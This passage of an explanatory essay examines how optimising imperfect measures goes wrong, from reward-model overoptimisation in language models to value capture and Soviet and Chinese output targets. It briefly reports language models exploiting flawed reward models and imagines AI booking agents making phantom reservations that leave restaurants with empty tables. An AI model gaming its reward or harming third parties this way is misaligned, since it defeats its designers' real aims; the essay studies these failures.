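Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping early. The designer first estimates the largest angle by which the proxy could be wrong. The agent then stops once the proxy's gain per step, as a share of its full rate, drops below the sine of that angle. For 45 degrees the threshold is 0.71, so the walker stops at the fence. If the fence had run north-north-east, following it would again have added 0.38 per metre to the proxy, but 0.92 to the true value. The walker would still have stopped, because the rule uses only the size of the possible error, not its direction.

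In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. Losses were smaller when the proxy was nearly right. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates the angle. The rule therefore makes most sense where a fall would do serious harm and a missed gain would do little.

The best-known curves of this shape come from language models. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models from the GPT-3 family against reward models that had learned from a "gold standard" reward. Karwowski and colleagues report that performance on the gold standard rose and then fell, and that the effect was milder with larger reward models and more training data. Those language models are several generations old, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about current systems.

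Later work has made the fall harder to explain by heavy-tailed errors alone. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, which should not cause a fall if they are independent of the true value. The more likely explanation is that the errors were not independent. Training pushes a language model towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model may overrate the bad ones.

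### Must a slightly wrong objective end badly?

One wrong rating led to a crash in the railway example, but a mistake in an objective is not always fatal. Cross and colleagues show that the number of wrong ratings needed to guarantee the worst outcome depends on how many outcomes people regard as perfect. If there are finitely many possible outcomes and people regard none as perfect, one wrong rating can be enough. If people regard some as perfect, the ratings generally have to be wrong for all of those and at least one more. With 100 possible outcomes, 30 of them perfect, that takes at least 31 wrong ratings. People are therefore much safer if they would be fully content with many different outcomes.

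When outcomes vary continuously, a catastrophic objective can pass any test of agreement with people's values that doesn't require perfect agreement. Roughly, the proof constructs such an objective by taking people's own values and adding a very narrow spike at the outcome they like least. Cross and colleagues admit that this is not a natural objective.

The proof also assumes unlimited optimisation. Suppose the spike covers one outcome in a million. An agent that compares a thousand random outcomes has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it, while an agent that compares ten million will almost certainly find it.

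If an objective includes everything people care about but weighs it wrongly, an agent that optimises fully still ends at a point where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it might serve as many cheap meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. The harm that wrong weights can do depends on how bad the worst such end point is, so the weights matter much less if people could live with all of them.

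### What to check in a real case

Bevan and Hood point out that four situations look the same to an official who sees only a report that an organisation has met its target. The organisation may be doing well overall, or it may have neglected work that nobody measures. It may have met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or it may have missed the target and hidden the fact.

Data that the organisation does not control can help to show whether a reported improvement is real. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said the same. The pattern of results near a threshold can also suggest that records were altered. In ambulance services that had not altered their records, the number of responses fell gradually with each successive minute, while other services had a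 suspicious spike at the eight-minute threshold.

The district in the teaching example uses its measure to choose winners, so it could test its top schemes again with new pupils and a different exam. If errors are normal and as variable as true merit, schemes that scored 4 should average about 2 the second time. If they fall back to the average for all schemes, their first scores were mostly error. A correlation across all the schemes would not show whether the top scores reflect merit, because it can be high even when those scores mean very little.

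Whether an imperfect measure helps or harms also depends on who has the most to gain from an inflated score. If the weakest performers face the harshest penalties and also keep the records, their scores are likely to be the most inflated, and selecting by score can then give worse results than selecting at random.

When people change what they do to meet a target, the effect depends mainly on whether the omitted good competes with the target for time, money or space. Slower gains from the same effort suggest that the easy improvements have run out and that further ones may come at the expense of something else. They don't prove it, because the walker's gains slowed just as much at the fence that led towards the true value. Someone has to look at the omitted good directly to find out whether further gains help or harm it, as the eye hospital's staff did when they recorded which patients had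 lost their sight.

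## Why do losses of agency, information and coordination go unseen?

The eye hospital's staff could count the patients who had lost their sight because blindness is recorded in patients' medical notes. Losses of agency, information and coordination seldom leave such a record. They tend to build up slowly and are often visible only by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Much of the loss falls on groups, while most data describe individual people and transactions. People also need agency, information and coordination to notice and correct a bad measure, so losing them makes the loss harder to find.

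### Slow losses in annual figures

Most performance measures record a *flow*, an amount produced or used over a period, such as the timber cut in a year. Skill, trust and knowledge are closer to *stocks*, amounts that carry over from one year to the next, like the trees still standing. A high flow can come from a healthy stock or from one that people are using up, and the flow alone doesn't show which.

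Suppose a stock of 100 grows by 5 percent a year. If people use 5 percent of it each year, it stays at 100 and yields 5 a year indefinitely. If they use 10 percent, the first year's yield is 10, but the stock shrinks by 5 percent a year.

| Year | Stock at start of year (10% use) | Yield at 10% use | Yield at 5% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
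| 14 | 51.3 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 48.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

For fourteen years, the heavier use yields more per year than before, while the stock falls by about half. The total yield since the start stays ahead until year 33. If people went back to 5 percent after year 14, the decline would stop, but they would get only about 2.4 a year. To rebuild the stock to 100, they would have to leave it alone for about fifteen years.

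An attentive manager who takes 10 percent of the stock each year would notice the yield falling. But a manager with an annual target might hide the fall, even unintentionally, by taking a growing share of the stock. If people take exactly 10 units every year from a stock that starts at 100, output stays steady for fourteen years, but only about 2 units are left at the end.

*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells the history of German forestry from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. In the eighteenth century, foresters began to plant timber trees at regular intervals, without undergrowth. Timber production and tax revenue rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But the soil degraded without leaf litter and varied plants, and the uniform forests were more vulnerable to storms and disease. The damage became visible only after several generations, when foresters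 had to add fertiliser and reintroduce birds and insects.

Unlike timber, skill and trust can grow with use. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues mention in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that pilots who rely heavily on autopilot can lose some of their flying skill. Here the skill declines through disuse, but an airline's record of safe flights could still look good until an autopilot failed. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists this short-term emphasis as a common fault of metrics.

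These losses go unseen partly because they are slow, but also because few people measure them. People can track slow changes if they try. Companies publish balance sheets, and fisheries scientists estimate how many fish remain, but hardly anyone keeps a similar record of how far colleagues trust one another. Some losses are also sudden. Trivedi and colleagues point out that social arrangements can shift rapidly once enough people change their behaviour, and that reversing the shift may be costly or impossible.

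### Freedom that behaviour does not show

The economist Amartya Sen separated agency from well-being in lectures he gave in 1984. Well-being is how a person's own life is going, including their health and comfort, while agency is their pursuit of whatever they value, which may include aims that make their life worse. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen calls these two perspectives on a person, "neither of which can subsume the other". When Mahatma Gandhi fasted in protest at British rule in India, he exercised his agency in a way that reduced his well-being.

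Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, compares the fasting Gandhi with a starving famine victim. A record of their nourishment would look the same for both, but Gandhi could have eaten. Sen calls this kind of real opportunity a *capability*.

Sen also imagines a woman called Natasha who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes, she loses both the evening she wanted and the freedom to choose it. If they order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but they have taken the decision away from her. Sen treats this second loss as a violation of the *process* aspect of freedom and accepts that capabilities alone cannot account for it.

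A count of people who went out that evening would include Natasha whether or not going was her choice. Asking people if they are satisfied can also miss a loss of choice, because people can get used to having few choices. Robeyns recounts Sen's argument that we should not regard a contented slave or an oppressed housewife as leading a good life.

Any claim about cause and effect needs a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, such as the comparison with Scotland for the English waiting-time targets. Agency is harder to study this way because part of its value lies in the options a person did not take. If one city ordered Natasha to go out and another left her alone, she would be out in both. To detect the difference, researchers would have to ask what else she could have done and what would have happened if she had refused.

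In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) describe agency as the fact that people want things, know things and act to get what they want. They imagine a school that trains a model to predict whether extra help would get each pupil through a final exam. The model's accuracy does not show how much each pupil would benefit from passing, or whether the pupils it selects want the help. Some may turn it down and leave places empty.

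Giri, in *Rethinking Human Well-Being*, argues that Sen's separation of well-being from agency is unhelpful and that Sen says too little about how people develop themselves. The second objection matters here because Natasha already knows what she wants, while people in real institutions are often still working that out, and a measure can influence what they come to want.

### When people adopt the measure as their own aim

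The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this influence *value capture*. In *Value Capture* (2024), he sets three conditions for it. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Something in their surroundings, often an institution, presents a simplified version of those values, such as a score. The person or group then lets that version, without adapting it, dominate their decisions in that part of life. His opening example is a couple on a long European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they had not reached the step goals on their fitness trackers.

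His main case is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine US News & World Report. Before the rankings, students often read about a school's mission, visited it and thought about what they wanted from a legal career. Some schools specialised in research and others in corporate law or social activism. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that, once the rankings appeared, most students simply wanted to get into the "best" school on the list. Most schools with a distinctive mission dropped it, because schools that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants.

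Nguyen separates the ranking's effect on school administrators from its effect on students. The administrators may have kept their old values and only responded to pressure, but many students seem to have skipped the work of forming their own. It is hard to know how many, because some of the evidence comes from online discussions, which may attract the applicants who care most about rank, and because wanting a high-ranked school can be sensible when employers also look at the ranking.

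The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a clearer example. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry reports that the committee behind it published the ranking with a long report and an explicit warning that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments still worked hard to rise in the ranking. A higher place brought no concrete reward, but they may have wanted the prestige.

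A person can use a number without value capture if they stay in control of it. For example, they might follow a step goal for a few months, then change it if they don't feel any healthier. Capture can also be partial. An academic may sincerely say that they value truth and wisdom but judge each of their papers by its citations. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, and a survey of academics' values would not detect it.

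One reply is that people often welcome such aims. They buy fitness trackers for the extra motivation, and a tool that helps them do what they already meant to do seems to add to their agency. Nguyen accepts this and adds that shared scores make people's aims clearer and easier to explain to one another. Neth points out that a proxy lets people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure.

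*The Value of Value Capture* goes further and argues that capture can be essential to a good life. A simple rule may help someone with an addiction because it displaces subtler values, in which they could always find a reason for one more drink. The same applies whenever decisions that each look reasonable would together leave a person worse off than a fixed policy would.

Nguyen objects to value capture because people usually do better with values they have adjusted to their own lives. He doesn't argue that it is always wrong, and he is undecided about whether it violates autonomy. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and he enjoyed the sport again. If the scale had captured him, he would not have made that change. People can't adjust an institution's measure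 to suit themselves, because the institution needs it to mean the same thing everywhere.

Both arguments can be right. A drinker who counts sober days may have chosen that aim carefully and would probably endorse it again on reflection. A climber who keeps chasing grades after the sport has started to make them miserable has lost something, even if they chose the aim freely. The important question for agency is whether people can still revise an aim that serves them badly.

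People can lose valuable aims even when they set the target themselves. In a slightly fictionalised story from Nguyen's own university, humanities staff worked together to protect their departments from budget cuts. They agreed to seek 5 percent more posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work, but a changing group of representatives could not have tracked creativity from year to year. He calls this *value swamping*. A large group needs a simple shared target to coordinate, so it may have to give up some information about what its members want. Nguyen thinks the loss is worth accepting for vaccination or climate change, but not for fitness or music.

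### Losses that belong to groups

A service can make everyone worse off even though each user would pay to keep it. Imagine 100 people who can choose whether to use an app. The table gives each person's gain or loss compared with a world where nobody uses it.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | 0 for each person |
| One person uses it alone | +1 for that person |
| Everyone uses it | −2 for each person |
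| Everyone except one person uses it | −5 for the person who abstains |

The first person to join gains 1, so the app can attract its first user. Once all 100 have joined, each is at −2, but anyone who left alone would drop to −5, so they all stay.

Economists sometimes value a free service by asking people how much money they would need to give it up. Each of these users would demand 3, the difference between −2 and −5, which would put the app's value at +300. Its true value is −200, because all 100 people are 2 worse off than they would be without it. Their answers would be accurate, but each person would be answering about leaving alone, while the loss comes from everyone using the app together. If they were asked what they would pay for everyone to leave at once, each would offer up to 2, which would reveal the loss of 200. Economists have asked students both kinds of question about social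 media.

In the example, the answer is wrong only because users make life worse for people who abstain. If abstainers always stayed at 0 and each user gained 2, everyone would demand 2 to leave, and the resulting valuation of +200 would be correct.

Using data about individuals does not in itself hide these losses. The Human Development Report Office's *The Capability Approach and Human Development* (2016) notes that all the well-known ethical approaches to judging a society use data on individuals, and argues that they can do so without ignoring social surroundings. In the app example, the loss of 200 is the sum of 100 individual losses, but the survey misses it because it values choices that people make one at a time.

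Trivedi and colleagues imagine a similar failure in a city where competing AI systems book restaurant tables. To secure seats for their users, the systems make phantom reservations, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though each system has done what its designers asked.

Groups can also lose information that no individual has lost. Suppose ten people check a document, and each has a 20 percent chance of spotting a certain error. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10). If they all learned from the same source and always notice the same things, the chance is 20 percent. Testing each checker separately would not reveal this loss, because each one's ability is the same in both cases.

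Another of Trivedi and colleagues' scenarios describes how radiology could lose information in this way. Junior doctors learn from scans that an AI system has already annotated, while senior doctors get out of practice at reading scans unaided. The doctors confirm the system's suggestions, and the system learns from their confirmations. Eventually the doctors catch fewer of the errors that the system misses. This is a prediction rather than a finding. Testing the system and the doctors together might not reveal the problem if the examiners rely on the same annotations.

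### Losing the means of correction

The planners who maximised happiness and neglected beauty could still have learned about the loss from residents. But residents would need to know that the streets had got worse (information), feel free to complain (agency) and be able to act together if the planners ignored them (coordination). When optimising a measure weakens these, any other loss it causes is likely to last longer.

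Numbers can discourage complaints even when nobody is punished for complaining. In *Objectivity Laundering*, Nguyen argues that metrics look like scientific facts, so people don't realise that someone chose what to count, and that their clarity makes it seem that nothing is left to investigate. In *Value Capture*, he suggests this happens because people are more willing to accept a claim when it is easy to take in. Psychologists have found this effect with clear fonts and familiar ideas. Nguyen's extension of it to numbers is plausible, but he offers it only as a suggestion.

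Sen sees public discussion as the safeguard. He refuses to draw up a fixed list of capabilities for all societies, partly because citizens should be able to keep debating what belongs on it and how much each item matters. He contrasts this with hiding the judgement in a mechanical convention, such as treating income as the standard of how well off a person is. His safeguard works only if citizens are well informed and free to object.

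People do discover bad measures, which limits this argument. Sociologists documented what the law school rankings had done, and the British government decided to drop the EBacc. Outsiders can often see what insiders have stopped noticing. Trivedi and colleagues add that when people come to see an arrangement as illegitimate, they resist it, work around it or withdraw until it collapses. So damage to these goods probably delays correction more often than it prevents it, though a late correction may come as a breakdown.

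### Indirect signs of a loss

*Exit* and *dissent* are the most useful signs of lost agency. People who find a target oppressive may leave, refuse to take part or object, as when pupils turn down a place on the school's programme. But when nobody leaves, people may be content, or they may be trapped like the app's users. It helps to ask them what they would lose by leaving and whether they would leave if others did. The second question can also reveal a loss of coordination.

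A lack of complaints is much more reassuring in an office where critics keep their jobs than in one where they don't. Value capture can silence dissent without any threat, so it is also worth checking whether people ever accept a lower score for the sake of something the target leaves out.

One sign of a loss of information is a drop in the diversity of sources that people rely on. A simple count of sources can miss this drop because it ignores how much each source supplies. The effective number of sources, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, takes this into account. If ten sources each supply a tenth of what people read, the effective number is 10. If one supplies 91 percent and the other nine supply 1 percent each, it is only about 1.2. The formula assumes that the sources are independent, but ten newspapers that print the same agency story amount to one source. Diversity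 also does not guarantee accuracy, since ten independent rumours can all be false.

*Error-correction time*, the time from when an error occurs to when someone fixes it, is a more direct test. It helps to measure the time before the error is reported separately from the time after. If nobody reports an error for a long time, people may lack the information to notice it or may be afraid to speak. If they report it quickly and agree that it is an error, but nobody fixes it for years, the more likely problem is coordination. The average leaves out errors that nobody reports, so an organisation can seem to correct its mistakes quickly because it misses most of them. To check for this, it can plant a few harmless errors and count how many people report.

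## What happened when central planners steered by output targets?

For about sixty years, planners in Moscow steered most of the Soviet economy by output targets. People who noticed mistakes were afraid to report them, so few were corrected. Since the Soviet archives opened, historians have been able to compare some of the reported figures with what happened, and economists have done similar work on China in the 1950s.

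### How a plan target worked

*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) describes how the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set broad priorities, which planners turned into quotas for each ministry and region. The ministries and regions then divided their quotas among individual factories, farms and offices. A factory's quota was usually for *gross output*, the total value of what it made at fixed official prices. Quotas for crops and timber were set by weight or volume. A manager's rewards and reputation depended largely on the ratio of output to plan.

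In lecture notes on Soviet planning, Grigoriadis explains that managers received no bonus if they fell short of 100 percent of the plan, and only a little extra if they exceeded it. In 1943 a tank factory in the Urals reported completing its August plan on 31 August, although it did not finish until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to do, but it soon reported that plan complete too and won third prize in a national competition. It finished the September tanks in mid-October.

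*The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958), by the British economist Alec Nove, popularised the term *success indicators* for the measures officials used to judge Soviet enterprises. Each indicator distorted production in a different way. Gross output included the cost of materials, so a workshop that made a coat from cloth worth 80 roubles instead of 40 raised its output by 40 roubles without doing any more sewing. A target in tonnes favoured heavy products, and Nove later wrote that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick. The best-known example, a factory that met its plan by making one giant nail, comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*.

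### Why managers hid what they could produce

Planners usually based each year's target on the previous year's result. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, because a good year raised the target and a bad year seldom lowered it. This gave managers a reason to hide how much they could produce.

Suppose a factory can make 120 units in a normal year and 110 in a year when its supplies arrive late, which happens half the time. The manager earns a bonus of 25 percent of salary for reaching the target of 100. If the manager always makes exactly 100, he or she earns the bonus every year. If the manager makes 120 in a normal first year, the target rises to 120 and stays there. The factory then reaches its target only half the time, so the bonus averages 12.5 percent. The table shows the total bonuses, as percentages of a year's salary, for a small and a large reward for beating the plan in the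 first year.

| Manager's choice | First year | Each later year, on average | Total over 3 years | Total over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide capacity | 25 | 25 | 75 | 125 |
| Reveal it, with a small reward (35) | 35 | 12.5 | 60 | 85 |
| Reveal it, with a large reward (60) | 60 | 12.5 | 85 | 110 |

When the reward is small, a factory gains from hiding capacity within two years. Planners then lose up to 20 units a year without knowing it. The output figure is accurate, but planners can no longer use it to judge how much the factory could produce, which they need to know to write the next plan.

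In the table, a manager who expects a large reward and a new job within three years does better by producing at full capacity immediately than by hiding some of it. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues likewise question the conventional view that the ratchet makes managers produce less than they can.

Managers also protected themselves by ordering more materials than they needed and repeatedly asking for new equipment, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Ratchet Effect*. Equipment cost them little because an enterprise did not have to cover its costs from its sales, a condition economists call a *soft budget constraint*. New capacity did not count towards the target until a state committee had certified it, and by then the manager usually had another project under way.

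According to Harrison, people who had left the Soviet Union told the American economist Joseph Berliner that managers rarely dared to invent output from nothing but often "borrowed" it from the next month, as the tank factory did. Later surveys of emigrants also found that false reporting was common but usually small. In the cases that reached the Communist Party's investigators between 1943 and 1962, the typical false claim was much larger, at 16 percent of the plan, though large frauds were presumably more likely to be investigated.

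### The Ryazan meat campaign

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised to catch up with the United States in meat production. His economists told him this was unrealistic, and he agreed they were right, but only "arithmetically", according to LSE (2023). He needed a region to lead the way and chose Ryazan, a farming area south-east of Moscow.

*Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reconstructs Ryazan's meat campaign from party archives. The region had delivered 48,400 tonnes of meat in 1958, and its plan for 1959 was 51,000. The regional party conference pledged 75,000. Aleksei Larionov, the regional party leader, telephoned Khrushchev to report this, and three days later an official arrived from Moscow to ask for 150,000. In December 1959 the region announced that it had reached that figure. Investigators later traced the sources of the meat.

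| Source of the reported meat | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Meat that the region really produced | 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, even from shops in Moscow | 39,500 |
| Live cattle held back for fattening, many of them counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
| Meat that farms bought back from local shops on paper and submitted again | 16,800 |

These add up to 147,500 tonnes, close to the figure in the announcement. The purchases were legal, but they only moved food from one region's account to another's. They also helped put Ryazan's collective farms almost 350 million roubles in debt. To find more meat, officials seized animals from farms and households, and the region slaughtered hundreds of thousands of cattle. That reduced the herd needed for the next year's meat, yet Larionov had already promised 200,000 tonnes for 1960.

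The meat figure also hid the fact that the people who had to carry out the pledge could not refuse it. At a meeting in October 1959, Larionov asked his closest allies among the district secretaries whether they would meet their quotas. They said yes and the others followed, so a count of pledges would have shown unanimous support. One secretary recalled that nobody asked how they would do it.

Local people tried to raise the alarm. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev that the farms had fulfilled the plan on paper and asked where the meat was. The district secretary called a meeting at which thirteen speakers attacked Evtiukhin's character and demanded his expulsion from the party. More than sixty local dignitaries signed a denial, and Evtiukhin backed down. A senior official in Moscow later asked how anyone could have doubted so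 many comrades, but one man had organised the signatures, so they were not independent evidence. The truth still came out within a year, and Larionov killed himself in September 1960.

Pressure from above cannot fully explain the fraud. Kirov region also had a bullying leader who wanted a national meat record, but it cheated only modestly. Gorlizki attributes the difference to trust. Deceiving Moscow with meat sales that existed only on paper required farms, shops, procurement agencies and accountants to cooperate. Larionov's circle in Ryazan could coordinate this because its members had worked together for a decade, while officials in Kirov barely knew one another well enough to take such risks.

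### Soviet whaling

Whaling crews faced the same kind of target and responded by catching too many whales. Planners treated whaling as a branch of fishing and judged it by the mass of the catch. The Soviet whaling scientist Berzin, whom FEE quotes, complained that even rotten whales counted towards gross output. Crews earned a bonus of 25 percent of salary for meeting the plan and 60 percent for reaching 120 percent of it, according to a presentation by Clapham and Ivashchenko (2012). Planners often set the next target equal to the last catch. The large bonus gave crews less reason to hold back than the factory manager, who gained only a little by beating the plan.

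Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and failed to report almost 180,000 of them to the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits. Two fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks in two Antarctic seasons between 1959 and 1961. Coastal whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand soon closed because too few whales were left. In the North Pacific, the annual catch of sperm whales rose from 3,269 in 1961 to 15,205 in 1966. Catch figures counted only the whales killed each year, so they did not show how quickly the living population was shrinking.

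The officials in charge knew that whale stocks were being lost, but nobody's pay depended on preventing it. In 1962 scientists with the fleets wrote that three stocks of humpbacks were "almost completely wiped out". Inspectors on one fleet reported that 4,391 of its 6,006 kills in 1966 broke the rules, and that it had still missed its target. In 1968 the same fleet received two telegrams at once, one with an order to stop killing undersized whales and the other adding 12,000 tonnes to its plan. When the inspectors tried to enforce the rules, the catch collapsed, and the ministry told them to help meet the plan.

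The false reports also damaged coordination between countries. Whaling nations hunted the same whales and relied on one another's figures to set limits. Soviet crews killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission concluded that hunters were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards females, which were in fact already severely depleted.

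Output targets were one of several causes. Other countries had also overhunted whales, the commission's limits were too high, and Japan falsified its figures too, though on a smaller scale. Soviet officials told crews that if they spared a whale, a capitalist fleet would take it, which was partly true. A shared stock that nobody owns tends to be overused under any economic system. But the plan removed one of the usual checks on overhunting. A Soviet fleet could keep hunting after a lack of whales would have bankrupted a private company, as long as the state was willing to pay for it.

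### Grain quotas in China

In 1958 the Chinese government launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly and merge farms into large communes. That December the party leadership announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, twice the 1957 figure, according to Alexander's *The Great Famine*. EBSCO's *Great Leap Forward famine* estimates that the real harvest was about 200 million tonnes. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died of hunger from 1959 to 1961, nearly all in the countryside.

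The usual explanation is that leaders set impossible harvest targets, local officials claimed to have met them, and the state then took grain based on those false reports. Chinese History for Teachers' *Great Leap Forward Overview (大跃进)* calls this the "exaggeration wind". The government blamed local leaders for it.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that exaggerated harvest reports are not enough to explain the deaths. They calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas still had about 2,329 calories per person per day. That is nearly three times the 804 they estimate people needed to stay alive, so the food must have been distributed very unevenly. They also find that death rates were higher in regions that produced more grain per person.

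Meng and colleagues argue that officials fixed each region's quota in advance, using harvest figures often two or more years old. The state took a larger share from regions it expected to produce more, and it could not adjust the quota when a harvest failed. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions that each need 100 tonnes of food and also supply a city.

| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B |
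|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 |
| Harvest after a fall of 20 percent | 200 | 136 |
| Left after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 |

After the bad harvest, region A goes hungry even though it grew more grain than region B. Together the two regions still have 201 tonnes, which would be just enough to feed both. The harm comes from the gap between the expected harvest and the real one, which is 40 tonnes in region A and only 27 in region B.

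Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. The estimate depends on how they reconstruct what officials expected each province to produce. Because official harvest figures may be false, they also estimated harvests from weather, land and population, and used the 1990 census to see where few people born around the time of the famine had survived. Both checks showed the same pattern. Their explanation is compatible with others, including exaggeration, which would have raised the expected harvest and widened the gap between it and the actual harvest.

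The lost information was how much each place had harvested that year. Deliveries to the state did not reveal it, since a village could hand over its full quota and then starve. The quotas were rigid partly because local leaders had earlier understated harvests to keep grain and overstated them to win favour. A quota that doesn't depend on this year's reported harvest gives nobody a reason to falsify the report, but it also isn't lowered when a village honestly reports a bad harvest. The leadership did not change the quotas when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, and it did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the deaths had occurred.

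### Why better indicators were not enough

Soviet economists knew that gross output was a poor measure. In 1962 Evsei Liberman proposed in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, that planners judge enterprises by profit instead, as Germain recounts. Three years later the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, introduced a similar reform. His *On Improving Industrial Management* (1965) called for less emphasis on gross output and more on sales, profitability and quality. Managers also gained more say over investment, wages and bonuses.

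The change removed some absurdities, since a factory could no longer count goods that nobody would take toward its target, and wasting expensive cloth lowered its profit. But officials still set the targets. Managers still expected a good result to bring a harder target the next year, so those who had once hidden spare capacity could now hide possible savings.

Profit also depends on prices, and officials set those too. Suppose a pan costs 10 roubles to make and has an official price of 12, while a tractor part costs 9 and has an official price of 8. A factory seeking profit will make pans, even if tractors are standing idle because they lack the part. In a market the shortage would tend to push up the part's price, but in the Soviet Union it stayed at 8 roubles until an office in Moscow revised it.

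Sales were a weak test for a similar reason. Almost anything sells when goods are scarce and the buyer has no other supplier. A successful factory also could not use its profit to buy more steel, because the state still allocated most materials. Ministries remained responsible for their industries' output, so they kept pressing factories to produce more. The reform changed the indicator but kept the ratchet, the official prices and the supply system.

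### Knowledge that planners could not collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that planners lack something more basic than a good indicator, because nobody knows every resource, every production method and everyone's preferences. If someone did, working out the best plan would be a matter of logic. But this knowledge is scattered among many people, and much of it concerns particular times and places. One person knows that a machine is idle this week, another that a lorry is returning half empty. Such facts may be out of date by the time they reach the capital, and the statistics that planners use have to lump together things that differ in place or quality.

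Hayek argued that prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Everyone who uses tin then has a reason to use less, and some will look for substitutes, although hardly any of them know why the price rose. Each user needs to know only the price, and can decide where to save tin because they know where they need it least.

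A price is also a single number that guides decisions, but it works differently from a plan target. Nobody orders a factory to raise the price of tin, and people who use tin can respond to its price however they choose. The price can still leave out a great deal, such as pollution from the mine.

Hayek's argument fits the Chinese case well, since the facts about each harvest were local and reached Beijing too late. It explains less about Ryazan, where people who knew the truth wrote to Moscow and their superiors silenced them. It explains least about whaling, because the ministry had its own inspectors' reports. Prices would not have protected the whales either, since a living whale in the open sea belonged to nobody and had no price.

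The political scientist James Scott, whose history of German forestry shows the harm done by planting only what foresters could count, made a related argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Distant officials cannot follow the detail of local life, so they rearrange it into a form they can record, which Scott calls *legibility*. His examples include permanent surnames, standard weights and maps of who owns which field, which make it possible to collect taxes and run vaccination programmes. But when officials reshape a place to fit their records, they can destroy practical knowledge that the records never contained.

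Collective farms were legible in this sense because it was easier to take grain from one large farm than from hundreds of households that could each hide a sack. Meng and colleagues describe how communes in China stored grain together, banned private storage and served meals in communal kitchens, while the government stopped peasants from moving away. These measures made the harvest easier to control, but they also removed the reserves and escape routes that families would otherwise have used when the crop failed.

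In Scott's account, legibility leads to the worst disasters only when officials are sure they can redesign society scientifically, the state has the power to force their design on people, and the population is too weak to resist. English hospital waiting lists were also highly legible, but patients, researchers and journalists could all complain about the targets' effects.

### Could better computers have helped?

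Some of the planners' difficulties came from a lack of computing power. They kept a *material balance* for each major product, a table showing where the supply would come from and who would use it. A change in one table affected many others. More oil from Siberia required more machinery and roads, which required more steel, which required more coal. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) explains that planners could not trace all these effects.

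The economist Wassily Leontief worked out a mathematical solution to this part of the problem. If d is the list of goods a country wants left for final use, x is the total it must produce, and A is a table of how much of each good it takes to make one unit of each good, then x = Ax + d. The solution is x = d + Ad + A²d + …, where each term after the first is the inputs needed to make the goods in the term before it. If making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel, delivering 100 tonnes requires making 100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 125 tonnes.

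Leontief's equation shows what a plan requires but not which plan is best. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to identify the best plan. Suppose a planner has 12 tonnes of steel and 12 days of labour. A tractor takes 2 tonnes and 1 day, and a stove takes 1 tonne and 2 days. The planner values a tractor at 5 and a stove at 4. The best plan is four of each, worth 36.

The method also gives each resource a *shadow price*, the amount by which one more unit of it would raise the value of the best plan. Here it is 2 for a tonne of steel and 1 for a day of labour. At these prices a tractor costs 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and a stove costs 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so both just break even. A proposed bed that takes 1 tonne and 1 day and is worth 2.5 would cost 3, so the factory should not make it. The manager can work this out from the two shadow prices without seeing the rest of the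 plan.

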